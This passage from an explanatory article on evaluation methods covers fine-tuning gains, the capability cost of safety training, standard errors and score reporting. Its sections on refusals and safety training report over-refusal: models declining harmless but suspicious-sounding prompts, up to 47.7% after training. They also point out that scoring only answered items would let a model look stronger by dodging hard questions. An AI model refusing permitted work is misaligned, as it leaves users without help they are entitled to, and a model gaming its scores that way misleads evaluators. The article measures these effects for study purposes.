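Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for the advantage. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models were no better than older ones when the program scored the full text of each option. With lettered options, the newer models had a large lead on the same questions, similar to their lead on MMLU. Leaked answers should have helped them in both formats.

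Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

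The study left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Leaving them out may have made the remaining rankings look more consistent. Rankings also don't show how large the gains were. After practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it closely followed the amount of pre-training computation. A test that mostly reflects computation is a poor measure of the effects of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning uses very little computation.

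Giving models equal practice corrects for differences in preparation when the aim is to compare what they could do after training for a task. Zhang and colleagues call this "model potential" and recommend the comparison for people who plan to fine-tune the model they choose. Scores after practice don't measure the model as released. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and both the original and the fine-tuned version score 62% after the same practice. The fine-tuning made no difference to the score after practice, but without practice the released model still scores 60% rather than 50%.

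Giving models equal practice also doesn't separate familiarity with a test's format from the skill it is meant to measure. Practising on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the style of the test, so an advantage that disappears once other models have practised may still have been a real skill. A model that memorised leaked answers could keep its advantage, because practice on other questions doesn't teach those answers to the other models.

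### Refused questions

Safety training can lower a capability score simply by making the model decline some questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 400-item test, then undergoes safety training and refuses 40 items. It still gets 80% of the remaining 360 right, which is 288 answers, or 72% of the whole test:

overall score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered items = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

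The overall score shows how many correct answers a user would get, but not why that number fell. A model that answered all 400 items and got 72% right would have the same overall score as one that refused 80 and got 90% of the rest right. The refusal rate gives the share of questions the model didn't attempt, and accuracy on answered items shows how well it did on the others. If only accuracy on answered items were reported, a model could score higher by refusing difficult questions.

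Even with all three figures, readers may not be able to tell whether the model's ability to answer has changed, because the refused items may not be typical. They are likely to share a subject, such as chemistry or computer security, that was easier or harder than average for the original model.

| Refused items the original model got right | Other 360 items, right before | Other 360 items, right after | Change on those items |
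|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 280 (77.8%) | 288 (80%) | 8 more |
| 32 of 40 | 288 (80%) | 288 (80%) | none |
| 20 of 40 | 300 (83.3%) | 288 (80%) | 12 fewer |

In every row the model scores 80% before training and 80% on the items it answers afterwards. The evaluator can tell the rows apart by comparing the two models on the same 360 items, but still doesn't know how well the safety-trained model would have done on the other 40.

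Refusals also distort the correction for guessing, which assumes that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If the test has four options and the program counts refusals as wrong answers, the corrected score falls from 73.3 to 62.7. This overcorrects, because a model can't guess right on a question it refuses. Applying the correction only to the 72 questions the model answered wrongly removes 24 lucky guesses from the 288 right answers and leaves 264, or 66%. That is 90% of the original 73.3, as it should be for a model that knows as much as before and answers 90% of the questions. Some programs can't record refusals because they compare only the probabilities of the option letters.

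In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that the harmless questions in ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger safety behaviour such as refusal, so a lower score on them mostly reflects side effects such as forgotten knowledge. They instead used prompts that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, in English and five other languages. For each of four models, they altered a copy's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, then had GPT-5-mini judge whether the original or the altered copy gave more helpful answers.

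On the prompts closest to the borderline, refusals explained most of the lost helpfulness. On the other two sets, the two versions refused at nearly the same rate in most cases, yet the judge still often preferred the version without safety behaviour. When both versions answered, the most common reasons for this preference were more practical detail and broader coverage. Refusal rates and multiple-choice tests would not measure this loss. The comparison only approximates a before-and-after test, because removing the refusals from a finished model doesn't recreate the model that existed before safety training.

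### The measured cost of safety training

Researchers have called the loss of capability an "alignment tax" since at least 2021. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training data into this training greatly reduced the losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that a broader study by Lin and colleagues (2024) found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to the survey, merging models was the best remedy they tested, but Harmon and colleagues later found it unreliable.

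In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal responses contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long reasoning. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal and to 30.8% with SafeChain.

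The table shows their capability results converted into four units. AIME24 and MATH500 are free-response mathematics tests, so only the scores on GPQA, which has four answer options per question, need correcting for guessing.

| Dataset and test | Score before and after | Points lost | Corrected points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, AIME24 | 40.0% to 30.0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25% | 0.44 |
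| SafeChain, GPQA | 58.6% to 51.5% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12% | 0.29 |
| SafeChain, MATH500 | 91.6% to 87.4% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5% | 0.45 |
| DirectRefusal, AIME24 | 40.0% to 13.3% | 26.7 | 26.7 | 67% | 1.47 |
| DirectRefusal, GPQA | 58.6% to 35.4% | 23.2 | 31.0 | 40% | 0.95 |
| DirectRefusal, MATH500 | 91.6% to 48.8% | 42.8 | 42.8 | 47% | 2.44 |

The main conclusion is the same in every unit. Training on either dataset lowered every score, and DirectRefusal lowered each one more than SafeChain did. This order can't depend on the unit, because both versions started from the same model and the DirectRefusal version scored lower on every test.

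Which ability appears to suffer most depends on the unit. With SafeChain, MATH500 has the smallest loss in points but the largest in log-odds, where it is only just ahead of AIME24. The model kept 95% of its correct answers on MATH500, but its errors rose by half, from 42 to 63. With DirectRefusal, MATH500 has the largest loss in both points and log-odds, but the model lost the largest share of its correct answers on AIME24. Anyone claiming that safety training hurts one kind of reasoning more than another would therefore need to justify their choice of unit.

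How researchers run the experiment can affect the result more than the unit they report it in. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. MATH500 fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18.2 points instead of 42.8, while the GPQA score after training was the same as in the earlier study. They limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens. Such a limit can lower the score of a model that reasons at length without affecting one that reasons briefly, so it can hide part of a loss.

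Lost knowledge alone can't explain some of their other results. After training on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, a smaller model, s1.1-7B, scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, down from 28.7%. Random guessing on that test earns at least 10%, so a model that had forgotten everything but still chose an option for every question should have scored more than twice as high. The low score is more likely due to unfinished answers, refusals or answers the marking program couldn't read, but the average scores don't show which.

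Xie and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar style of the safety data caused much of the damage, so they had the model rewrite the data in its own words before training on them. With the original DirectRefusal data, the smaller model's average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and its average safety score was 99.5%. With the rewritten data, the reasoning average fell only to 48.7%, and the safety score was 96.3%. When they combined the rewriting with training only a small set of added weights, the reasoning average ended slightly above where it started, at 59.2%, and the safety score was 98.7%.

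Ten training examples were also enough to raise the safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. This fits the hypothesis, discussed in *EvalSafetyGap*, that some safety training changes refusals and other responses more easily than it changes underlying knowledge. The survey considers the evidence compatible with the hypothesis but not proof of it. But training on the full DirectRefusal dataset also reduced the share of safe but alarming-sounding questions that the model was willing to answer, from 100% to 49.8%.

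Newer methods try to prevent the loss during training. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. When a safety update would worsen reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested it on three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model, using five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average before | Average after | Range for five other methods |
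|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9% | 47.4% | 43.5% to 46.0% |
| 7 | 65.5% | 64.8% | 60.0% to 63.5% |
| 14 | 73.4% | 73.8% | 64.4% to 72.6% |

The averages support the claim that safety training need not reduce capability much. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method, and the other methods' losses range from nothing to 9 points. But an average can hide a loss on one test. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of 15% of its correct answers, while its scores on three of the other four tests rose slightly.

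The model also refused more harmless requests after safety training. Before training, it refused 4.7% of the prompts in three sets of safe but suspicious-sounding questions. After training, it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included examples of harmless requests to answer. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so the capability average of 64.8% apparently belongs to that version too. Safety training appears to have barely lowered this version's scores on mathematics and coding tests, even though the model refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

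## Uncertainty in raw and rescaled gains

In the *SAVeR²* study, safety training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.7 points. A change that small could come from random variation in the model's answers or from the choice of questions. The standard error measures this uncertainty, and researchers conventionally call a change statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero.

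### The standard error of a gain

When both versions of a model answer the same n items, each item adds 1 to the gain if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 if its mark stays the same. Let u be the share newly right and v the share newly wrong. The average of these values is the gain, u − v, and the average of their squares is u + v. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

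standard error = √([u + v − (u − v)²] / n)

Model A rose from 50% to 60% on 400 items, with 15% of items newly right and 5% newly wrong. The variance of the per-item change is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the standard error of the gain is 2.2 points. Model B rose from 90% to 95%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors each way, are 5.7 to 14.3 points for A and 2.3 to 7.7 for B.

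Someone who has only the total scores, p₁ and p₂, might treat them as results from two separate sets of questions:

standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

This gives 3.5 points for A and 1.9 for B. Both figures are too large because most questions that were hard for the original model are still hard for the fine-tuned one, and this shared difficulty cancels when we subtract one mark from the other. For A, comparing the marks question by question reduces the uncertainty as much as using 2.6 times as many questions would.

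The paired calculation is old, but few AI developers used it when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024) recommended it for comparing language models. The paper also gave a formula for the number of questions a test needs. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 6 points on 400 items with A's rate of changed answers. If safety training lowered such a model's true score by 5 points, the developer would fail to find a significant loss more than a third of the time. Finding no significant loss on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that the training caused no loss.

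### What rescaling does to the error

A linear rescaling, such as the correction for guessing, multiplies the gain and its standard error by the same number, so A's gain is 4.6 standard errors both before and after rescaling.

Normalised gain, the share of the headroom gained, doesn't behave like this, because its denominator is also a measurement. If w is the share of items wrong both times, h is the headroom and the ceiling is 100%, the standard error of a normalised gain g is approximately

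√(v + u(1 − g)² + wg²) / (h√n)

This comes from the delta method, which approximates a nonlinear formula with a straight line near the observed scores. The same method gives the standard errors for log-odds below. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the two models' gains are independent.

| Scale | Gain of A (standard error) | Gain of B (standard error) | Lead in standard errors |
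|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 (2.2) | 5 (1.4) | A by 1.9 |
| Chance-corrected points | 13.3 (2.9) | 6.7 (1.9) | A by 1.9 |
| Normalised gain, % | 20 (4) | 50 (10) | B by 2.8 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 (0.09) | 0.75 (0.21) | B by 1.5 |

Neither A's lead in points nor B's lead in log-odds is significant at the usual threshold. With only 400 questions, chance could account for either lead. B's lead is significant only in normalised gain. Since both models took the same test, an evaluator with the full records could compare their changes question by question and get a more precise answer.

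B's gain is 3.6 standard errors when measured in points and 5 when normalised, but the normalised gain isn't better evidence that training helped. If training had no effect, a changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The evaluator can therefore use the sign test, which calculates how often chance would split 32 changes at least as unevenly as 26 to 6. Its result is the same on every scale.

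The error in a normalised gain becomes very large when the starting score is near the ceiling. Suppose a model starts at 98% on 400 items, so it makes eight errors and each item is worth 12.5 percentage points of normalised gain. If training corrects four of those errors and introduces two new ones, the raw gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, and the normalised gain is 25% with a standard error of 27 points.

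Random error also biases an average of normalised gains. Suppose B's true score rises from 90% to 95%, but its starting score is measured as 88% half the time and 92% the other half. The normalised gains are then 58% and 38%, which average 48% instead of 50%. For a model whose true score rises from 98% to 99%, an error of one point each way on the starting score reduces the average from 50% to 33%.

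Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador (2026) prove in *Normal gains* that errors in test scores make the average of students' individual normalised gains too low. Their model assumes that the share of missing knowledge a student picks up doesn't depend on the starting score. Under this model, a single normalised gain calculated from the average scores is close to unbiased in large groups. Errors also create a false negative correlation between starting score and normalised gain, because a starting score that is too high by luck lowers the measured gain. Errors therefore can't explain the positive correlation of 0.43 that Nissen and colleagues found across physics courses.

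### Resampling the items

Instead of deriving a formula for every scale, an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the existing one. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and a normalised gain is one. The procedure for B is:

1. Keep each item's marks from before and after training together as a pair.
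2. Draw 400 pairs at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both scores from the drawn pairs, then the rescaled gain from those scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This gives an interval of about 28% to 68% for B and about 12% to 28% for A. The third step uses the guessing rate and the ceiling. If the evaluator estimated the ceiling by auditing a sample of questions, the calculation should also include the uncertainty in that estimate.

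Two shortcuts overestimate B's standard error, which is 10 points. Drawing the before and after marks separately ignores the pairing and gives 13 points. Resampling the raw gain but always dividing by the original headroom of 10 points gives 14, because it ignores that a draw with more of the initial errors also has more headroom.

The bootstrap fails for the normalised gain when the starting model makes few errors. If it makes four errors in 400, nearly 2% of the draws contain none of them, so calculating the normalised gain would require dividing by zero. Leaving those draws out would hide the problem, so it is better to report the raw gain and its interval.

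Small tests make confidence intervals unreliable even when no ratio is involved. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller with simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve for averages of many results. At 100 questions, nominal 95% CLT intervals for a single score contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. If a model gets every question right, both methods give an interval of zero width, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

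Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a stated assumption about the likely accuracies and update it with the results. In the simulations, the coverage of these intervals was close to the intended level, including for two models tested on the same questions. The method also works for odds ratios. However, the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumed. The choice of assumption matters most when a model has only a few errors left, which is also when reliable intervals are most important for normalised gains.

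### This test, or questions like it

A standard error means little unless the evaluator says what would vary if someone repeated the test, such as the model's answers to the same questions or the questions themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this distinction in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The best estimate of each may be the same number, but the estimate of generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

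Suppose A's gain has a variance of 0.19, of which 0.15 comes from randomness in the answers and 0.04 from real differences between questions in how much training helped. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces only the 0.15.

| Answers per question | Standard error for these 400 questions | Standard error for questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
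| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 point |

Averaging over repeated answers can greatly reduce the error of a paired difference in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to this error than the choice of questions did. In one example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's marks over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

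Making a model answer less randomly isn't a substitute for collecting repeated answers to each question. Wang compared a low and a high randomness setting on CRUXEval, a coding test, and found similar total error. At the low setting, more of that error came from the choice of questions, and repeated answers can't reduce that part.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared simple averages with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each language model's capability and each question's difficulty, much like an item response model. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population.

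According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, the methods gave similar accuracies but different margins of error. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated answers narrowed them, and the mixed model did so further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

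The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore put more of it into new questions for the table task and repeated answers for the logic task.

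The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which matter when the evaluator uses the method to measure a gain. Suppose the statistical model lets questions differ in difficulty but assumes that training raises the log-odds of success equally on all of them. If training helped more on some questions than on others, the model's interval for the gain can be too narrow. The evaluator can avoid this by letting the effect of training vary between questions.

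To claim that fine-tuning improved a model's ability in a subject, an evaluation needs generalised accuracy, because the claim includes questions outside the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough to show that a model now scores higher on a particular test, or when the questions themselves are the goal, as with a list of unsolved problems. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the training data contained the test questions, the gain won't carry over to new ones, even if its uncertainty interval is narrow.

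### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far treat the questions as independent. But many tests include several questions about one passage or several variants of one problem, and a model that learns to solve one variant will probably solve the others. If related questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

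Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small model's score varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points between draws of ten variants from each of ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.03.

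These figures are for single scores. When we subtract one version's score from the other's, whatever makes a template easy for both versions cancels, so the standard error of a gain depends on the correlation between the changes in score within a group of questions. If A's 400 questions came in 40 groups of ten and that correlation were 0.2, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.6 points.

The corresponding bootstrap resamples whole groups instead of single questions, but it needs many groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the right value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 85% with ten, and never when all the tasks came from one software project. The alternative is to estimate the correlation from earlier results on other templates, or from other models' results on the same tasks, and widen the ordinary intervals to match. This brought coverage to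 between 93% and 98% on the tests concentrated in few sources, at least for the average score of single attempts.

### Comparing the gains of many models

Psychologists have a separate worry about gains, which is that they can be unreliable even when both tests are reliable. Suppose that the tests before and after training have the same variance, s², and the same reliability, r₁ (the share of that variance that isn't random error), and that the scores on them have a correlation of r₂. The gains then have a variance of 2s²(1 − r₂), of which 2s²(1 − r₁) is error. The rest, as a share of the total, is

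reliability of the gain = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − r₂)

If each set of scores has a reliability of 0.9 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gains is 0.5. Half the variation in the gains is then random error, compared with a tenth of the variation in each set of scores. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the reliability of the gains falls to zero.

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, uses the general version of this formula to argue against relying on before-and-after differences. He accepts that they can be reliable when the tests are good and people truly change by different amounts, but thinks that careful studies often have stable tests and modest change. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, a study of people faking personality tests, considers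 the bad reputation of difference scores often unwarranted. It notes that they become more reliable when the two tests have very different spreads of scores, a case the equal-variance formula excludes.

For language models, this reliability matters when someone ranks many models by gain or looks for a link between gain and model size. If the gains have a reliability of 0.5, much of the ranking is luck, and any correlation with size will look weaker than it is. Reliability doesn't show whether a particular model improved. If fine-tuning raised 50 models by exactly 10 points each, the true gains wouldn't vary, so their reliability would be zero even though every model improved. *Beyond classical metrics*, on measurements in psychophysiology, likewise notes that even a perfect measure can give unreliable differences when everyone changes alike. For A and B alone, the standard error is the figure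 to use.

### Choosing a checkpoint and repeating the training

Developers usually save several checkpoints during fine-tuning, and if they test them all and report the best, they partly select for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints of A all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score varies independently around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, or about 62.3%. The reported gain would then be 12.3 points instead of 10. Even if training had no effect, the best checkpoint would show a gain of 2.3 points.

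Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same lucky guesses, which reduces the inflation caused by picking the highest-scoring one. The ordinary standard error doesn't account for this inflation because it assumes that only the chosen checkpoint was tested. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and measuring its gain on another, or by deciding before testing which checkpoint to report.

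Selection can also inflate a gain by making the baseline score too low. If a developer tests a model in 20 subjects and fine-tunes it on the worst one, the model's score in that subject was probably low partly by chance. The score would tend to rise on a second test with fresh questions even without training. Testing both the original and the fine-tuned model on the same fresh questions removes this effect.

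All these intervals describe one trained model, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to release it. But anyone claiming that a training method works must also account for how the result would vary across repeated training runs. Resampling questions can't measure that variation, so it has to be estimated from separate runs. Wang explains that errors in answers to different questions are independent and partly cancel in the average, whereas the random settings of a training run can affect answers to many questions at once. When he compared models trained with different random settings, significant differences were more common than expected by chance on one benchmark and less common on another.

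A few runs give only a rough estimate of the average final score. In the invented example, repeated runs of A's fine-tuning had final scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 95% interval for the average would extend about 5 points each way with three runs and 1.4 points with ten. With three runs the multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96, because three results give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If every run uses the same 400 questions, the interval applies only to those questions. A claim about the method's effect on the wider ability also has to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

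## What to report, and in what form

An evaluator who has calculated a gain and its interval still has to decide whether to report the raw change, a standardised change, or both. Psychologists and medical researchers have had written guidance on this for decades, while AI evaluators mostly have drafts and voluntary formats.

### The case for raw change alone

Anyone with the answer key and the model's answers can check a raw score. A report that model A went from 200 to 240 correct answers out of 400 doesn't depend on a reference group, an estimated ceiling or a statistical model, so the developer has fewer chances to pick the method that makes the result look best. Other researchers can convert the raw scores to a scale they prefer.

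Guidance in psychology is similar. In 1999, an American Psychological Association task force advised researchers to prefer an unstandardised measure, such as a difference between two averages, when its units are meaningful in practice. Its example was the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Thom Baguley went further in *Standardized or simple effect size* (2009), arguing that simple (unstandardised) effect sizes are better for most purposes. A standardised effect size also depends on the reliability of the test, the range of people tested and the design of the study, so it can change even when the treatment works equally well.

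The length of a benchmark can change the effect size of a given raw gain. Suppose the true scores of a group of models average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Random error increases the measured spread, especially on a short test. If the score on each question varies independently, the measured standard deviation is about 5.5 points on a test of 400 questions and 8.2 on a test of 50. A gain of 10 points is then an effect size of 1.8 on the long test and 1.2 on the short one.

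A point on a benchmark is harder to interpret than a count of cigarettes. Few readers know what more a model can do if it gets ten more answers right on a particular test, or how many of those answers it could have guessed. Reporting raw scores also leaves the developer free to choose the test, the prompt and the marking program. Hugging Face's improved marking program, for example, raised mathematics scores without any change to the models.

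### The case for standardised change alone

Readers compare gains across tests even when the units are not comparable. If a developer reports gains of 10 points on both a two-option test and a free-answer test, many readers will treat them as equal, although the first becomes 20 points after correction for guessing. Publishing only corrected gains would prevent that mistake. Combining results also requires a common scale. Sterrett and Pizzano could pool their studies of autistic children only by converting every change to a standardised effect size.

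Readers often can't recover raw scores from scaled ones. A normalised gain of 50% could be a rise from 50% to 75%, from 90% to 95% or from 98% to 99%. Readers can undo a correction for guessing if they know the number of options and the scores weren't clipped, but to undo a z-score they need the reference group's mean and standard deviation. With the raw scores from before and after fine-tuning, the guessing rate and the ceiling, they can calculate any of these figures except the z-score. This is the best reason to publish the raw scores even when a scaled score is the main result.

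### What an unlabelled scale costs

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user tried to calculate the published scores for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The user followed Hugging Face's documentation and used the leaderboard's own results file, but only two of the six scores matched.

| Benchmark | Published score | User's calculation |
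|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.19 | 18.48 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 10.35 | 10.35 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| GPQA (science) | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 9.57 | 18.61 |

The user's code did not correct the MMLU-Pro score for guessing, and nobody in the thread pointed this out. Correcting the raw score of 18.61% for the leaderboard's 10% guessing rate gives (18.61 − 10) / 90, or 9.57%, which matches the published figure.

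The results file had two accuracies for IFEval, 18.48% for whole prompts and 31.89% for individual instructions. Another user guessed that the leaderboard averaged them, which gives 25.19. The thread closed without an explanation for MATH or GPQA. Both tests have several parts, and the user's code gave each part equal weight, so a different weighting could account for the gaps.

A user developing a way to compress models wanted to compare the results with published ones. If the compressed model had scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, it would have lost 1.6 points from the original's raw score of 18.61%, but it would have appeared to gain 7.4 points over the published scaled score of 9.57. A column heading such as "corrected for guessing at 1/10", with the raw score beside it, would have prevented the confusion.

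### Reporting both

Under item 26 of the 2025 CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklist, reports of clinical trials should give both the absolute and the relative effect, with confidence intervals, for outcomes that either happen or don't. An answer marked right or wrong is the same type of outcome.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes a trial in which 31.9% of patients treated early died or depended on oxygen, compared with 38.2% of those treated later and more selectively. The absolute difference is 6.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 9.9), and the relative reduction is 16% (interval 7% to 25%).

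The guideline recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect because neither gives a complete picture. Doctors and patients tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure. The absolute difference depends on how common the outcome was to begin with, so it is harder to apply to other patients. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 edition, describes relative effects as generally more stable across different starting risks.

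That stability may not carry over to training. In the physics courses that Nissen and colleagues studied, normalised gain rose with the starting average. Evaluators would have to test whether each fine-tuning method removes a similar share of errors from weak and strong models.

An AI version of the CONSORT rule would also need to specify whether relative changes are calculated from errors or from correct answers. In the trial, early treatment raised the share of patients with good outcomes from 61.8% to 68.1%, which is a 10% relative increase in good outcomes but a 16% relative reduction in bad ones. The two figures differ much more for model B, which made 50% fewer errors and gave 5.6% more correct answers. An odds ratio avoids this ambiguity because switching from errors to correct answers only inverts it.

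Sterrett and Pizzano likewise advise clinical researchers to report two kinds of score. Reporting both takes more space, but the trial's absolute and relative effects fit in one row of a table, and a developer can put the details in an appendix.

A more serious objection is that authors can report both figures but emphasise the more flattering one. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B's score on MATH500 fell by 4.2 points, which is a 50% rise in errors. A developer could emphasise the first figure and a critic the second.

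Medical trials still rarely report both absolute and relative effects, despite the CONSORT guidelines. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both, and absolute effects were much rarer than relative ones. Authors may prefer relative effects because they look larger. They may also find them more convenient, since a common statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes produces odds ratios directly.

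### Fixing the scale in advance

Choosing the main scale before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking whichever one looks best. Clinical researchers write such choices into a trial's protocol, and under CONSORT they should distinguish planned analyses from those they thought of afterwards. CONSORT also recommends that researchers who state the target difference for a sample size calculation in both absolute and relative terms say which one they based the calculation on. For continuous outcomes, they should give the target difference in its natural units, the standard deviation and the standardised effect size.

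Before testing a fine-tuned model, a team could write a short, dated document recording the test, the version of the answer key, the marking program and how refusals will be treated. The team would also record the guessing rate, the ceiling, the formula for the main scaled gain and the result that would change its decision.

With A and B, a developer who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either a statistically significant win for B in normalised gain or a lead for A in percentage points that just misses the usual threshold for significance.

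Even with a plan, a developer can choose a scale that favors its model, because the starting score is usually known in advance. If the model starts at 90%, the developer can predict that any change will look larger as a share of the original errors than in percentage points. It could then plan to report an expected improvement as a share of errors, or an expected loss from safety training in points. The plan should therefore explain why the scale suits the decision, and the developer should keep the same scale from one release to the next. It would be better still for the benchmark's maintainers to set the scale, since they have less of a stake in any one model's result.

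If an audit finds faulty questions after the test, the planned ceiling is too high. The developer should then report both the planned figure and the corrected one, and label the correction as a later decision. Without the planned figure, readers can't tell whether the correction changed the conclusion.

### Rules for AI evaluations

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

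*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's advice that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft only suggests this, but following the suggestion would let readers count the answers that became right or wrong after fine-tuning. The draft's other reporting practices cover statistical uncertainty and the careful qualification of claims, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

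The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how results vary between runs. They point out that a system with 70% accuracy may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones in each run. If it fails on the same tasks, a developer can identify them and work on them. For a fine-tuned model, repeated runs would also show how many of the newly wrong answers come from training rather than chance.

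*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on NIST's draft. It asks evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, versions or dates, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't address the units of a gain.

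NIST has since moved on to uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with, for example, an internet search. Uplift is also a difference between two conditions, so it raises the same question about units. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, announces another draft, open for comment until 22 February.

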